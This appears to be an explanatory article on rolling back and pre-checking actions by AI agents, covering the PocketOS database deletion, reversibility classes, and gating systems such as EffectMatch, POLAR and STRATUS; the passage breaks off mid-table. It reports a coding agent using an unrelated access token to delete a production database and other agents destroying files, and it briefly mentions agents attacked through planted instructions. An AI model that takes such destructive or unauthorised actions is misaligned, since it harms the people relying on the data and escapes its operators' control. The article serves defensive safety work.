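# Rollback and Pre-Execution Verification of Autonomous System Actions

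## What it means to undo an action or to check it first

Rollback and pre-execution verification are two ways to limit the damage a machine can do when it acts without a person approving each step. Rollback returns a system to an earlier state after an action has gone wrong. Pre-execution verification tests a proposed action before it takes effect. Database engineers have relied on both for decades, and both now apply to agents, meaning software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tool calls. A tool call is a request to another program, for example to write a file, send a message or make a payment. Driverless cars pose a harder version of the problem because the physical world can't be restored from a saved copy. State is whatever an action can change, such as the rows of a database, the contents of someone's inbox, or the position and speed of a vehicle.

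### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to run bookings and payments. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident about thirty hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy kept separate from the production system that serves customers. When it encountered a credential mismatch, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single request to Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. The request deleted a storage volume. Crane wrote that this took nine seconds and that the backups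 were deleted too.

Early reports disagree about the details. Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, is the best source on most of them, though the company has an interest in the matter. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, did not know that it could also delete volumes, and complained that every Railway token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace or one project, and that this one had account scope, the widest available, but he concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious. Crane's complaint is still partly valid, because the narrower tokens restrict where a holder can act, and Abdelwahab mentions no ordinary token that allows changing domains but not deleting volumes.

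Railway's *Backups* documentation page warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, which is how Crane explained the loss. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion cascaded from the volume to its backups and made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard, but Railway also held disaster backups at another site. PocketOS had no recent backup that it could restore itself, so it fell back on a three-month-old copy. On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of it back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full". Neither identifies the copy that Railway used. Reports that PocketOS lost its data for good date from the days before the recovery.

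Restoration means returning the affected state exactly to what it was before the action. Railway's recovery of the database did this, or came close. Compensation means offsetting an effect with a later action, such as a refund, without restoring the earlier state. At PocketOS, Crane spent the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations. Some of the harm was neither reversed nor offset. Customers arrived that morning to collect cars from firms that had no record of them, and recovering the database on Monday could not undo that disruption. An action is irreversible when the people accountable for it can neither restore the affected state nor acceptably compensate for the effect. What counts as acceptable is a matter of judgement, so two companies may class the same deletion differently.

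The undo window is the time after an action during which restoration or compensation is still possible. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, but the volume had been deleted through Railway's programming interface, which allowed no undo window. The same deletion through Railway's dashboard would have left 48 hours. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told another customer, after a deletion on 13 April, that a deletion request through the programming interface took effect immediately and permanently. PocketOS therefore got its data back through a recovery that Railway had never promised. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to deletions through the programming interface.

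### The life of one action

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent that handles a company's invoices throughout. When the agent proposes a tool call to change invoice 4711 from pending to paid, nothing outside the agent has changed yet. Similarly, when a driverless taxi's software proposes a trajectory, a path for the car to follow, the proposal changes nothing on the road until the steering and brakes respond.

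The gate is the component that intercepts each proposed action, tests conditions, and allows, blocks or holds the action. A condition is a statement about the action and the state around it that must be true before the gate allows the action. "The vendor is not on the blocklist" is a condition for paying an invoice. "This volume belongs to staging alone" would have been a useful condition at PocketOS. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate layer onboard the company's driverless taxis that verifies the trajectories coming from the driving model. Waymo (2026) adds that this layer is itself AI-based, so it may also make mistakes.

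How much a gate can check depends on when it runs. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes that checking a whole plan in advance allows rejection before any irreversible effect, but requires a complete plan, which an improvising agent does not have. Checking each action just before it runs suits such an agent, but misses the combined effect of later steps. Reviewing the record afterwards covers the whole run, but comes too late to prevent anything in it.

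If the gate releases the invoice update, the change may not be permanent yet. Databases group changes into transactions. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) defines a transaction as a transformation of state that happens completely or not at all, survives failures once done, and is correct. The commit is the moment when an effect becomes permanent or visible to others. Before the commit, the database can discard the whole transaction and leave no trace in the stored data.

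Zhang and colleagues built a program, EffectMatch, that puts a second check into this gap. The application, and never the agent, states beforehand the set of changes it approves, *A*. EffectMatch runs the update in a transaction that it holds open, collects the changes that actually occurred, *E*, and compares the two:

- If the record of changes is complete and *E* = *A*, it commits.
- If the record is complete and *E* ≠ *A*, it rolls the transaction back.
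- If it cannot establish that the record is complete, it treats the outcome as indeterminate and does not let dependent work proceed.

For invoice 4711, *A* contains one change, from pending to paid. Suppose a trigger, a rule that the database runs on every such update, also inserts a notification that nobody approved. *E* then contains two changes, and EffectMatch discards both, even though the database reported success. A gate that read only the proposed command would have found nothing wrong. On 206 public business tasks, EffectMatch let every clean execution through and stopped every incorrect commit. It works only where the database can hold changes for inspection. A payment request to an outside service cannot be held this way, and if the reply is lost, the program can only halt the work that depends on it.

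The taxi has hardly any gap between release and commit. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that physical AI has no "reboot or reload or refresh" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Once the car has moved, it can correct the action only by making another manoeuvre. This works only from a recoverable state, which is a physical state from which a known manoeuvre can still bring the car to safety.

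After an action is committed, repair can't begin until someone notices the mistake, and the action may have looked proper at the time. The 1990 database paper *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* describes transactions that were valid within the system but turned out to be mistakes for outside reasons that emerged later. Standard recovery could not undo them. An agent can also act so quickly that a person has little chance to interrupt it. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported on an agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

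Agents are poor at noticing their own errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents working on questions and programming tasks. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents did nothing about it in 88% of those cases. An agent or a checking tool noticed a problem in 31% of all the runs, but no response fully removed the faulty state. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because an AI model did the annotation and the paper reports no agreement figures between human annotators.

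Repair, the last stage, can apply to the agent's own context or to the state of the world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that an operator can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but whether the world can be rolled back depends on the action. Restoring the agent does not reverse a payment that has gone out, and often it does not fix the agent either. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs, and that in 56 the restored agent would have repeated the error because the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule. None of those runs had an external effect, meaning a change in a system or person outside the operator's control. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory and state in agents, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer had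 one that reverses external effects.

### Judging the result instead of the proposal

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* for post-facto validation, in which people judge an agent's actions after they run. Supervisors usually approve code or commands beforehand, but reading code is hard, and seeing what it did is often easier. The paper compares this to judging a cake by tasting it rather than by checking the recipe. Post-facto validation depends on an undo that works.

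The GoEx prototype offers two kinds of undo. In the first, the model writes a second command meant to cancel the original. Other users can keep working in the database, but the cancelling command may be wrong, so GoEx first tests both commands on a small stand-in database in an isolated container. The second kind, which is slower but more dependable, holds a database transaction open until the user commits it or rolls it back. For files, it uses Git, which keeps earlier versions. Checking an action "after the fact" can therefore mean checking it after execution but before the commit, which is much safer than checking it after both.

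When an action can't be undone, Patil and colleagues fall back on damage confinement, which limits what the agent can reach so that the worst outcome is one the user can tolerate. A user might let an agent order pizza, since a delivery to the wrong address is tolerable, but deny it access to a bank account. An assistant might have permission to read email but not to send it. GoEx implements this crudely, by searching the user's request for the name of a service and releasing only that service's credentials, but the principle is sound. At PocketOS, a token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent had inferred about staging.

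One objection to judging actions by their results is that nobody can take back a result that someone has already seen. In the running example in *GoEX*, an assistant sends a sensitive email to the wrong recipient, who may have read it by the time anyone checks the result. Confinement avoids the harm by removing the assistant's ability to send email, but then the assistant cannot do its job. Patil and colleagues grant that unintended consequences could rule out their approach in many applications, and that for an audit report it may be better to check the process than the product. They argue from examples and a prototype, without an experiment comparing how well people judge proposals and results, so their claim that results are "often easier" to judge is plausible but unmeasured.

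### Why each defence needs the other

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, argues instead for checking first, because repair starts only when someone notices an error, and some errors give no sign. Althoubi tested 640 edits to 224 Python files. When an edit identified the lines to replace by number and the file had since shifted by one line, the edit landed in the wrong place and corrupted the file in 99.1% of trials, with no error message. Edits that quoted the exact code to be replaced either found it or stopped, which an agent can recover from.

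The drawback of checking actions first is the false block, the refusal of an acceptable action. Althoubi's checker for shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer, caught 95.8% of invalid commands but also rejected 10.0% of valid ones. It is designed to test only whether a command can run as written, not whether anyone wanted it. The PocketOS request was well formed and carried a genuine token, so a check of form alone would have passed it. Stopping it required a condition about the target that someone had thought of in advance. A condition can also be true when the gate tests it and false by the time the action runs, as when a company blocklists a vendor after approving an invoice but before paying it. Undo can correct such mistakes if someone notices them within the window.

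Sometimes an action can't be undone. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had wiped the finished season of a Swedish competition show. The backup system had failed, so the editors had to recut the season from raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. Whoever was at fault, only checking the deletion before it ran could have saved the edit, because there was no working backup.

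Undoing an action is itself an action, and its effects may also need checking. When PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup, customers who had signed up in those three months were missing from the database, but Stripe, the payment company, kept billing them.

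## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

A gate can release an action more freely if someone can undo it afterwards, so whoever builds the gate first has to work out which actions those are. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration:

- Someone recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action ran.
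- The actor already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

If an action fails any of these requirements, the most anyone can do is compensate for it. The PocketOS deletion met at most the first requirement, since only Railway could restore the data and the loss had already disrupted customers by then.

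Whether an action can be undone depends on the arguments of the call, the state around it and the actor, so the tool's name is a poor guide. A database tool that accepts any query can read one row or delete a whole table. Even a query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading, can call a function that changes data. State matters too. Waghmare and Sufi found that closing a browser tab destroyed an unsaved draft in some browsers and text editors but not in others, and that the documented undo for a Git commit did not fully work in the middle of a merge. The actor matters because an administrator who removes a colleague's access can grant it again, while an agent with permission only to remove access cannot.

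Reading can have consequences too. For example, opening a single-use link uses it up. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) deals with reads that change what an agent can do later, and its authors knew of no earlier benchmark that included them.

### Reversibility in planning theory

Automated planning is the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Its researchers call an action reversible in a given state if some later sequence of actions leads back to that state. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) added uniform reversibility, where one fixed sequence, the reverse plan, undoes the action whatever state it ran in. An engineer can attach an undo button to a uniformly reversible action. For other reversible actions, the right undo depends on the earlier state, and someone has to find it each time.

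Finding a reverse plan can be very hard. Morak and colleagues proved that with no limit on the plan's length, deciding whether an action is reversible is PSPACE-hard, as planning itself is. No known method solves every case of such a problem in time that grows only moderately with the problem's size. If the reverse plan must be reasonably short (polynomial in the size of the problem), checking reversibility is harder than finding an equally short ordinary plan. Intuitively, this is because the check must establish a way back for every state in which the action might run, whereas an ordinary plan has to work from only one starting state.

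Those results concern actions with all their details filled in, such as "cancel order 88". A tool is more like "cancel order *X*". *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, July 2026) shows that whether such a parameterised action can be undone is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. The question becomes decidable if the set of objects is fixed, or if one reverse plan has to work from every possible state. The paper's criterion for the second case is that the action and every step of its reverse plan may touch only facts that the action's precondition already fixes, which is a useful test well outside planning.

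For example, the call "change invoice 4711 from pending to paid" runs only if the invoice is pending, so the undo is always to set it back to pending. The call "set invoice 4711 to paid" runs whatever the status was. Afterwards, a formerly pending invoice looks the same as a formerly disputed one, so no fixed undo can restore the right status in both cases. A developer can fix this by putting the expected old value in the call or by saving the old value first, which is the first of the three requirements.

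The planning definition ignores cost, and an undo that costs more than the mistake is little help. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) adds costs and uncertain outcomes. In its online shopping example, returning a shipped item costs 10 and every other action costs 1. Undoing an order means getting the item back in the cart. Before shipping, the agent cancels the order, searches for the item and adds it again, at a cost of 3. After shipping, it must return the item instead of cancelling, which raises the cost to 12.

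Even those figures hold only if the agent is lucky. The item can sell out before the agent adds it to the cart, so the agent has to search again, and this can happen any number of times. The worst-case cost therefore has no limit, even if the agent is sure to succeed eventually. Canonaco and colleagues distinguish weak reversibility, where each outcome has some path back, from strong reversibility, where a policy guarantees the return. They suggest that an action without an acceptable limit on its worst-case cost may need a person's approval.

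They then tested 1,871 actions from standard planning benchmarks. They certified 900 as weakly reversible, but only 383 of these had a finite worst-case cost. Another 158 were irreversible. Their tests can prove a classification but don't always do so, and they left 813 actions (43%) undecided, even though the benchmarks are small artificial worlds where every effect is written down. An office agent's tools don't come with such a complete description of their effects, so in practice someone has to classify them by judgement.

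### Five classes and an office agent

Waghmare and Sufi offer a vocabulary for that judgement, with a suggested policy for each class:

| Class | Test | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The change meets all three requirements | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent state at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
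| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort, or the call changes access, credentials, availability or something physical | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | The call discloses information, destroys something for good or has another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone |

A call's class depends on the effects it would have if it succeeded as requested, given its arguments, the current state and the actor. Each effect has a class, and the call takes the highest of these. A call that nobody has classified counts as R4. An operator can lower a call's class by documenting a reason, such as a snapshot taken before each edit. If the snapshot fails, the call returns to its original class. No exception can lower the class of a call that still discloses information. Waghmare and Sufi also advise that a rule for lowering a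 class should describe a specific safe form of the call, because the absence of an obviously dangerous word is weak evidence that a call is safe.

Suppose that an agent works in a company's accounts department and proposes these six calls:

| Call | What undoing it would take | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoice 4711 | Nothing | R0 |
| Change invoice 4711 from pending to paid | The agent writes the saved row back | R1 |
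| Book a train ticket with a €15 cancellation fee | The agent cancels and the company loses €15 | R2 |
| Remove an auditor's access to a shared folder | An administrator grants access again | R3 |
| Pay invoice 4711 by bank transfer | The vendor agrees to send the money back | R3 |
| Email the company's payment history to the vendor | Nothing can, because the vendor has it | R4 |

Several of these classes depend on facts that are not in the call. The invoice update is R1 only if the agent is allowed to edit the row again and nobody outside has relied on the new status. If the vendor sees "paid" on a customer portal and ships the next order, the third requirement fails. The ticket is R2 until the train leaves. The payment is R3 if the vendor is honest, but if a fraudster has changed the bank details on the invoice, the money may be gone and the right class is R4. Saving the email as a draft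 instead of sending it would make the last call R1.

The scheme handles notifications awkwardly. If the agent deliberately emails the vendor, the action is R4, but if the invoice update triggers an automatic email, Waghmare and Sufi currently ignore the email and classify the update by whether the agent can restore the row. They acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance. A cautious operator should count the automatic email, since the vendor learns the same thing either way.

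People also disagree about what counts as undone. *Revisable by Design* sorts actions into four classes: idempotent (no change to the world), reversible, compensable and irreversible. It classes a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. That is reasonable if the email gave the wrong meeting time, but not if it leaked a salary list. Waghmare and Sufi's R4 is the safer default when the gate can't distinguish the two cases.

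These classes don't measure severity. A compensable action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it, and an operator may have good reason to stop an agent from reading medical records even though reading them changes nothing. Reversibility is one input to the gate's decision, alongside permissions and limits on amounts.

### How well the labels hold up

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most common standard for connecting agents to tools. With AI assistance, they produced draft labels of R0 for 333 tools, R1 for 31, R2 for 18, R3 for 39 and R4 for 115. Of the 203 tools that change anything, more than half are irreversible in their broadest use and only 31 are restorable.

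Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Of those ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. The match rate was 51%, partly because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool. Weighting the results by the registry's mix of classes gives a match rate of roughly three quarters.

The ratings matched for 28 of the 34 R0 tools and 30 of the 34 R4 tools, but for only one of the 31 R1 tools. Sufi moved 15 of the other 30 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. R1 lets an agent change things without asking, so it is the worst class in which to have unreliable labels. The disagreements came partly from different assumptions about who might have seen the change and who could carry out the recovery.

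The review is weak evidence for or against the accuracy of the ratings. Sufi is a co-author, and 139 of the 148 ratings were AI proposals that Sufi approved in batches. Some proposals contained mistakes, including one that rated a browser search tool R0 because the AI overlooked an option to write the results to a file. No independent reviewers have yet classified the same tools without seeing each other's answers.

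It would take less work to rely on the hints that MCP lets developers attach to their tools, such as that a tool is read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into classes for the 481 tools they could compare, and 118 of the results differed from the registry. The translation never yields R2, because the hints can't express compensation. Using the hints instead of the registry would change whether the agent has to ask for approval for 61 tools, removing the requirement for 20 and adding it for 41. Ten tools that the registry puts in R4 had hints that translated to R0. Some of the registry's labels may be wrong, but hints alone are too coarse, and the MCP specification warns against trusting them unless they come from a trusted source.

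For a test closer to real use, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs and counted where their gate would have stopped to ask. The runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. The gate also tracked each session. Once an agent had read any data, the gate classified every call that could send data out as R4 unless its destination was on an approved list. They compared the gate with a simple rule that asks before every write.

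In 29 runs, an attack succeeded and the researchers could tie it to a particular action. The gate would have required approval before all 29 of those actions, and the simple rule before 18. The gate caught the other 11 only because it treated web requests as possible leaks, since an agent can send data out in the address it requests. When the researchers treated web requests as ordinary reads, the gate caught 18, the same number as the simple rule.

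The five classes did not reduce the number of questions. Across 1,209 harmless runs with 8,761 calls, the gate would have produced 1,904 questions and the simple rule 1,895. Saving copies of files in advance would have removed only one of those questions, because almost none of the harmless calls were qualifying file changes. On this evidence, the session rule improved security and the finer classes added little beyond the split between reading and writing, though a workload with more file editing might change this result.

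The replay has other limits. All the runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, and Waghmare and Sufi had to assign classes to 106 benchmark tools that were not in their registry. A recording also can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal, or whether the person asked would have given the right answer. For these reasons, the researchers do not conclude that their system reduces harm in production.

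### Searching for an undo before acting

Some researchers have tried to compute reversibility instead of declaring it tool by tool. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) trained a model to estimate how likely one state is to come before another. If two states always occur in the same order, as when a vase is intact and then broken, the step between them is probably irreversible. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as a forerunner but uses relations written by hand instead, so that people can inspect the assumptions.

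POLAR is a gate that looks for a way back before it releases a call. A human curator first describes each tool that changes something, using five tiers. Each description carries a weight *w* between 0 and 1, which expresses the curator's confidence in it:

| Tier | Relation | Score of the step |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool exactly reverses this one | *w* |
| T2 | The change is reversible while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
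| T3 | Another tool compensates for this one at some loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | The call uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| T5 | The effect leaves the system, as with a sent message | 0 |

When the agent proposes one or more calls, POLAR works backwards from the last, looking for a step that undoes each one. It checks any conditions against the current contents of the database. If it finds a complete inverse sequence π, it gives the sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step, φ(π) = min φ(*u*) over all steps *u*. It blocks the call if there is no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. For example, with *w* = 0.9, a compensable step scores 0.81 and passes if the loss is 0.1, but scores 0.72 and fails if the loss is 0.2.

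POLAR scores an undo sequence by its weakest step, which is a sensible way to treat irreversibility because one irreversible step prevents a full undo. This method handles accumulated losses poorly, since ten steps that each lose a tenth of the value score the same as one such step. POLAR adds up losses only to choose among sequences that have already passed the threshold. The result can also depend heavily on where that threshold is set. Among logged airline decisions where POLAR had candidate sequences to score, 37% had one that reached 0.80, while all had one that reached 0.50. POLAR also doesn't simulate the state after the call or test the undo, so the sequence it finds is only a hypothesis about recovery.

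Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench with six models, attempting 150 runs for each pair of model and domain. Average task reward rose in eight of the eighteen pairs. The clearest gains were for weaker agents on airline tasks, where the small model Qwen3-8B went from 0.35 to 0.46. The two strongest agents mostly did worse. Qwen3.5-27B scored lower in all three domains, and gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on retail tasks. All six models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the effect on a leading agent is unknown.

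The calls that POLAR blocked may explain the retail losses. It blocked 150 attempts by gpt-oss-120B to return delivered items and 103 to exchange them. A return may be hard to reverse, but it can be what the customer asked for, so a gate that blocks every irreversible action will also block a lot of legitimate work.

Task reward measures whether a task ended as the benchmark intended, not whether the gate prevented harm. Kang and colleagues had no independent labels for which of the 1,745 blocked calls were harmful or unauthorised. A block can even raise the reward for the wrong reason. If the correct outcome is to leave a booking unchanged, an agent that can't change bookings succeeds without any judgement about reversibility.

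In one experiment, Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to T1, the tier for exact inverses, on airline tasks. No airline tool has an exact inverse, so the restricted version blocked almost every change. It improved the reward of Qwen3-8B by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of experiments. The search for an inverse sequence may therefore have contributed nothing to the full version's gain. POLAR gives an auditable reason for each refusal, but Kang and colleagues concede that they have not yet shown it is better than a trivial blocker.

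### How common irreversible actions are

A registry counts available tools, but agents use some far more than others. The best figure for actual use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API. Of these, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Such actions are probably concentrated in particular kinds of work.

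The figure is rough. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified each call separately, using only the context sent with it and no information about the customer's wider systems. That context often would not have shown whether a deleted file had a backup or whether a payment was real or part of a test. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and Anthropic notes that sampling by call gives more weight to work that involves many repeated file edits. Such edits are usually easy to reverse, so the share of irreversible actions in customer service or finance could be much higher.

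Still, the gap between 0.8% of calls and the 21% of registry tools in R4 is a reason not to judge a task by its list of tools. *Revisable by Design* judges tasks this way, using a reversibility ratio ρ, the share of a task's available tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. It concludes that at least (1 − ρ)*n* of an agent's *n* actions will on average be costly or impossible to undo. That follows only if the agent uses the riskier tools at least in proportion to their number. For example, an agent with ten tools, one of which sends payments, may read files all day and make only one payment, which is far less than a tenth of its actions.

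However, the mix of tools is changing. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 public MCP tools for the UK AI Security Institute and estimated their usage from downloads. Tools that modify something rose from 27% to 65% of usage between November 2024 and February 2026. This share doesn't measure irreversible actions, because it includes changes that can be undone, such as file edits, and downloads don't show whether an agent ever called the tool. Stein attributes the rise to general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. These tools are the hardest to classify in advance, because one click may open a menu and the next may submit a payment. A registry that classifies each tool by its broadest effect therefore has to treat every click as irreversible.

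## Restoring files, databases and running systems

An operator who controls the storage can use four long-established methods to save the earlier state needed for exact restoration: write-ahead logs, snapshots, version histories and delayed deletion. These methods save different things and fail in different ways, so operators usually combine them.

### Four ways of saving the earlier state

Before a database changes its stored data, it appends a description of the change to a write-ahead log and makes sure the description has reached the disk. If the machine crashes in the middle of a transaction, the database reads the log when it restarts, reapplies the committed changes and discards the rest.

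A log also helps with mistaken changes that the database has already committed. Suppose an agent wrongly marks every invoice as paid at 14:07. An administrator can load last night's backup onto another machine and replay the log up to 14:06, which is called point-in-time recovery. This requires extra writing for every change, disk space for all the log since the last backup, and time to replay it. The whole recovered database is as it was at 14:06, so any payments that staff recorded at 14:30 are missing until someone adds them.

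A snapshot captures a whole disk or volume at one moment. Copying a terabyte could take hours, so many storage systems use copy-on-write instead. The snapshot starts as a list of pointers to the blocks already on the disk. When a program later changes a block, the system keeps the old version for the snapshot and stores the new one separately. If an agent changes 5 GB of a terabyte volume, the snapshot takes up roughly 5 GB, which makes it practical to take one before each risky action. However, the snapshot usually shares a disk with the data it protects, so a disk failure can destroy both. It also normally leaves out the contents of the computer's memory. A database restored from one starts up as if the power had failed when the snapshot was taken, and has to recover from its own log.

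Version histories keep past versions of each file, so a person can restore one file and leave the others alone. Git does this for source code, and many cloud storage services do it for any kind of file. Each new version takes up more storage. Git saves only what someone has staged or committed, so if an agent discards a day of edits before then, Git cannot restore them.

Delayed deletion hides data immediately but removes it only after a fixed period, such as Railway's 48 hours. Until the period ends, the deletion is easy to undo, but the operator pays to store the data, which remains on disk even if a customer has asked the company to erase it. Delayed deletion also doesn't protect against overwriting, such as when an agent replaces every customer's address with the wrong one.

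Copies made from the bad data can survive any of these methods. If an administrator restores the invoice table, a search index or the agent's own notes may still list the invoices as paid. *Always-On Agents* therefore defines recoverability to include derived state and the decisions that the bad data affected.

### What checkpoints in coding tools leave out

Some coding tools take their own snapshots. Anthropic added checkpoints to its coding agent, Claude Code, in September 2025. The tool saved the state of the code before each change, and the user could restore the code, the conversation or both. At launch, checkpoints covered only edits the agent made with its own file-editing tools, so they missed files it deleted with shell commands and changes a person made in another program. Anthropic advised users to keep using version control.

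*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers more, recording file changes throughout the agent's workspace, the folder it works in. Rewinding reverses later edits, restores deleted files and removes new ones. It can't undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes in programs that run outside the workspace. The PocketOS deletion was a network request, so this kind of checkpoint would not have reversed it.

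Partial restoration can also leave a system in a state that never existed. Suppose an agent removes a column from a test database and updates the code to match. If the user restores only the code, the program will query a column that no longer exists.

### STRATUS and the no-regression guarantee

Restoring a running service is harder because it consists of many programs that affect one another. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for agents that repair failures in cloud services without human help. Two of its agents detect and diagnose the failure, and have read-only access. A third, the mitigation agent, makes changes, and a fourth undoes them if they don't help.

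STRATUS needs a number for how bad things are, so Chen and colleagues define the severity of a state *s* as

μ(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|

Here |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of broken service commitments (such as a promised response time) and |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive, and a complete outage has infinite severity.

The mitigation agent works in transactions of at most 20 commands:

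1. It takes a lock so that no other agent can change anything, and records the starting state.
2. It runs the commands in order.
3. It commits if the service is still up and its severity is no higher than at the start. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the starting state.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent tries to repair a service with a severity of 15. It stops the service, switches it to a new image (the packaged program that the service runs) and starts three copies. The image is bad, and severity rises to 24 and then 30. Because severity is now higher than it was at the start, the transaction aborts and the undo agent returns the service to a severity of 15.

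A successful upgrade in the same set of examples goes from 15 up to 22 and then down to 11. Undoing the work when the value rose to 22 would have prevented this repair, so STRATUS compares only the start and end of a transaction.

Chen and colleagues prove by induction that no visible state has a severity above *b*, the severity when the failure was detected. The first visible state has severity *b*. Each later one follows a read, a commit or an abort. A read changes nothing, the commit rule ensures that severity is no higher than before, and an abort returns the service to its state before the transaction. Severity therefore never rises from one visible state to the next.

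The proof is correct, but it relies heavily on faithful undo, the assumption that the undo agent always restores the starting state exactly. STRATUS tries to ensure this by refusing any command that has no matching undo. It blocks some destructive commands and replaces file deletion with a move to a backup volume. Before each change, it saves the affected resource's earlier state on a stack, and the undo agent works back through the stack from the most recent change.

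This works well on Kubernetes, the cloud platform that STRATUS manages, because operators declare the state they want and the platform works towards it. The agent can undo a change by declaring the earlier state again. But if the bad image wrote corrupt records to a customer database before the transaction aborted, restoring the old image won't remove them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains a practical challenge for application data and for interactions with the outside world.

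The word "visible" is also narrow here, because the intermediate severities of 24 and 30 are hidden from the other agents but still affect the service's customers. A live service can't hide unfinished changes from its users the way a database can. The limit of 20 commands is therefore useful, even though the induction doesn't need it, because it restricts how much an agent can do before STRATUS compares the severities. Chen and colleagues chose 20 because success rates had levelled off after about 15 steps.

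The definitions leave two other gaps. Severity counts only alerts, commitments and machines, so a change that affects none of these will pass. For example, an agent could shorten how long the company keeps its backups, and the transaction would commit. The second gap is that the lock restricts only the agents, so severity can still rise above *b* if an engineer makes a mistake or another disk fails while the agents are reading.

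To find out what undo contributed, Chen and colleagues removed parts of STRATUS and ran it on two benchmarks of simulated cloud failures. The table shows how many problems each version solved:

| Version | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Full STRATUS | 9 | 9 |
| Retries, but no undo between attempts | 3 | 9 |
| One attempt only | 2 | 2 |

Undo accounted for six of the nine successes on AIOpsLab. Without it, each new attempt started with the failed changes from the last one still in place, and the average run took 1,222 seconds instead of 812. Undo made no difference to the number of problems solved on ITBench. In eight of those problems, the simulated fault disappeared when the agent restarted the affected programs, so there was little damage to undo. Restarting would not fix a lasting fault such as a wrong configuration.

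The benefit of undo therefore depends on how much damage a failed attempt does. The benchmarks are small, and the results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A current model might need fewer attempts or clean up better after failed ones.

### When someone else has changed the data since

STRATUS allows only one agent to write at a time. In an office, people keep working after the agent has made its mistake, and restoring the old version of a file can erase what they have done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this later-writer problem with three ways of restoring a text file:

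- Whole snapshot: put the saved file back, whatever has happened since.
- Restore only if unchanged: put it back only if nobody has edited the file since the agent did.
- Three-way merge: compare the saved file, the agent's version and the current version, then remove the agent's changes and keep the later ones.

They used four versions of the file, with different character sets and line endings, and got the same result for all four:

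| Later edit by a colleague | Whole snapshot | Only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
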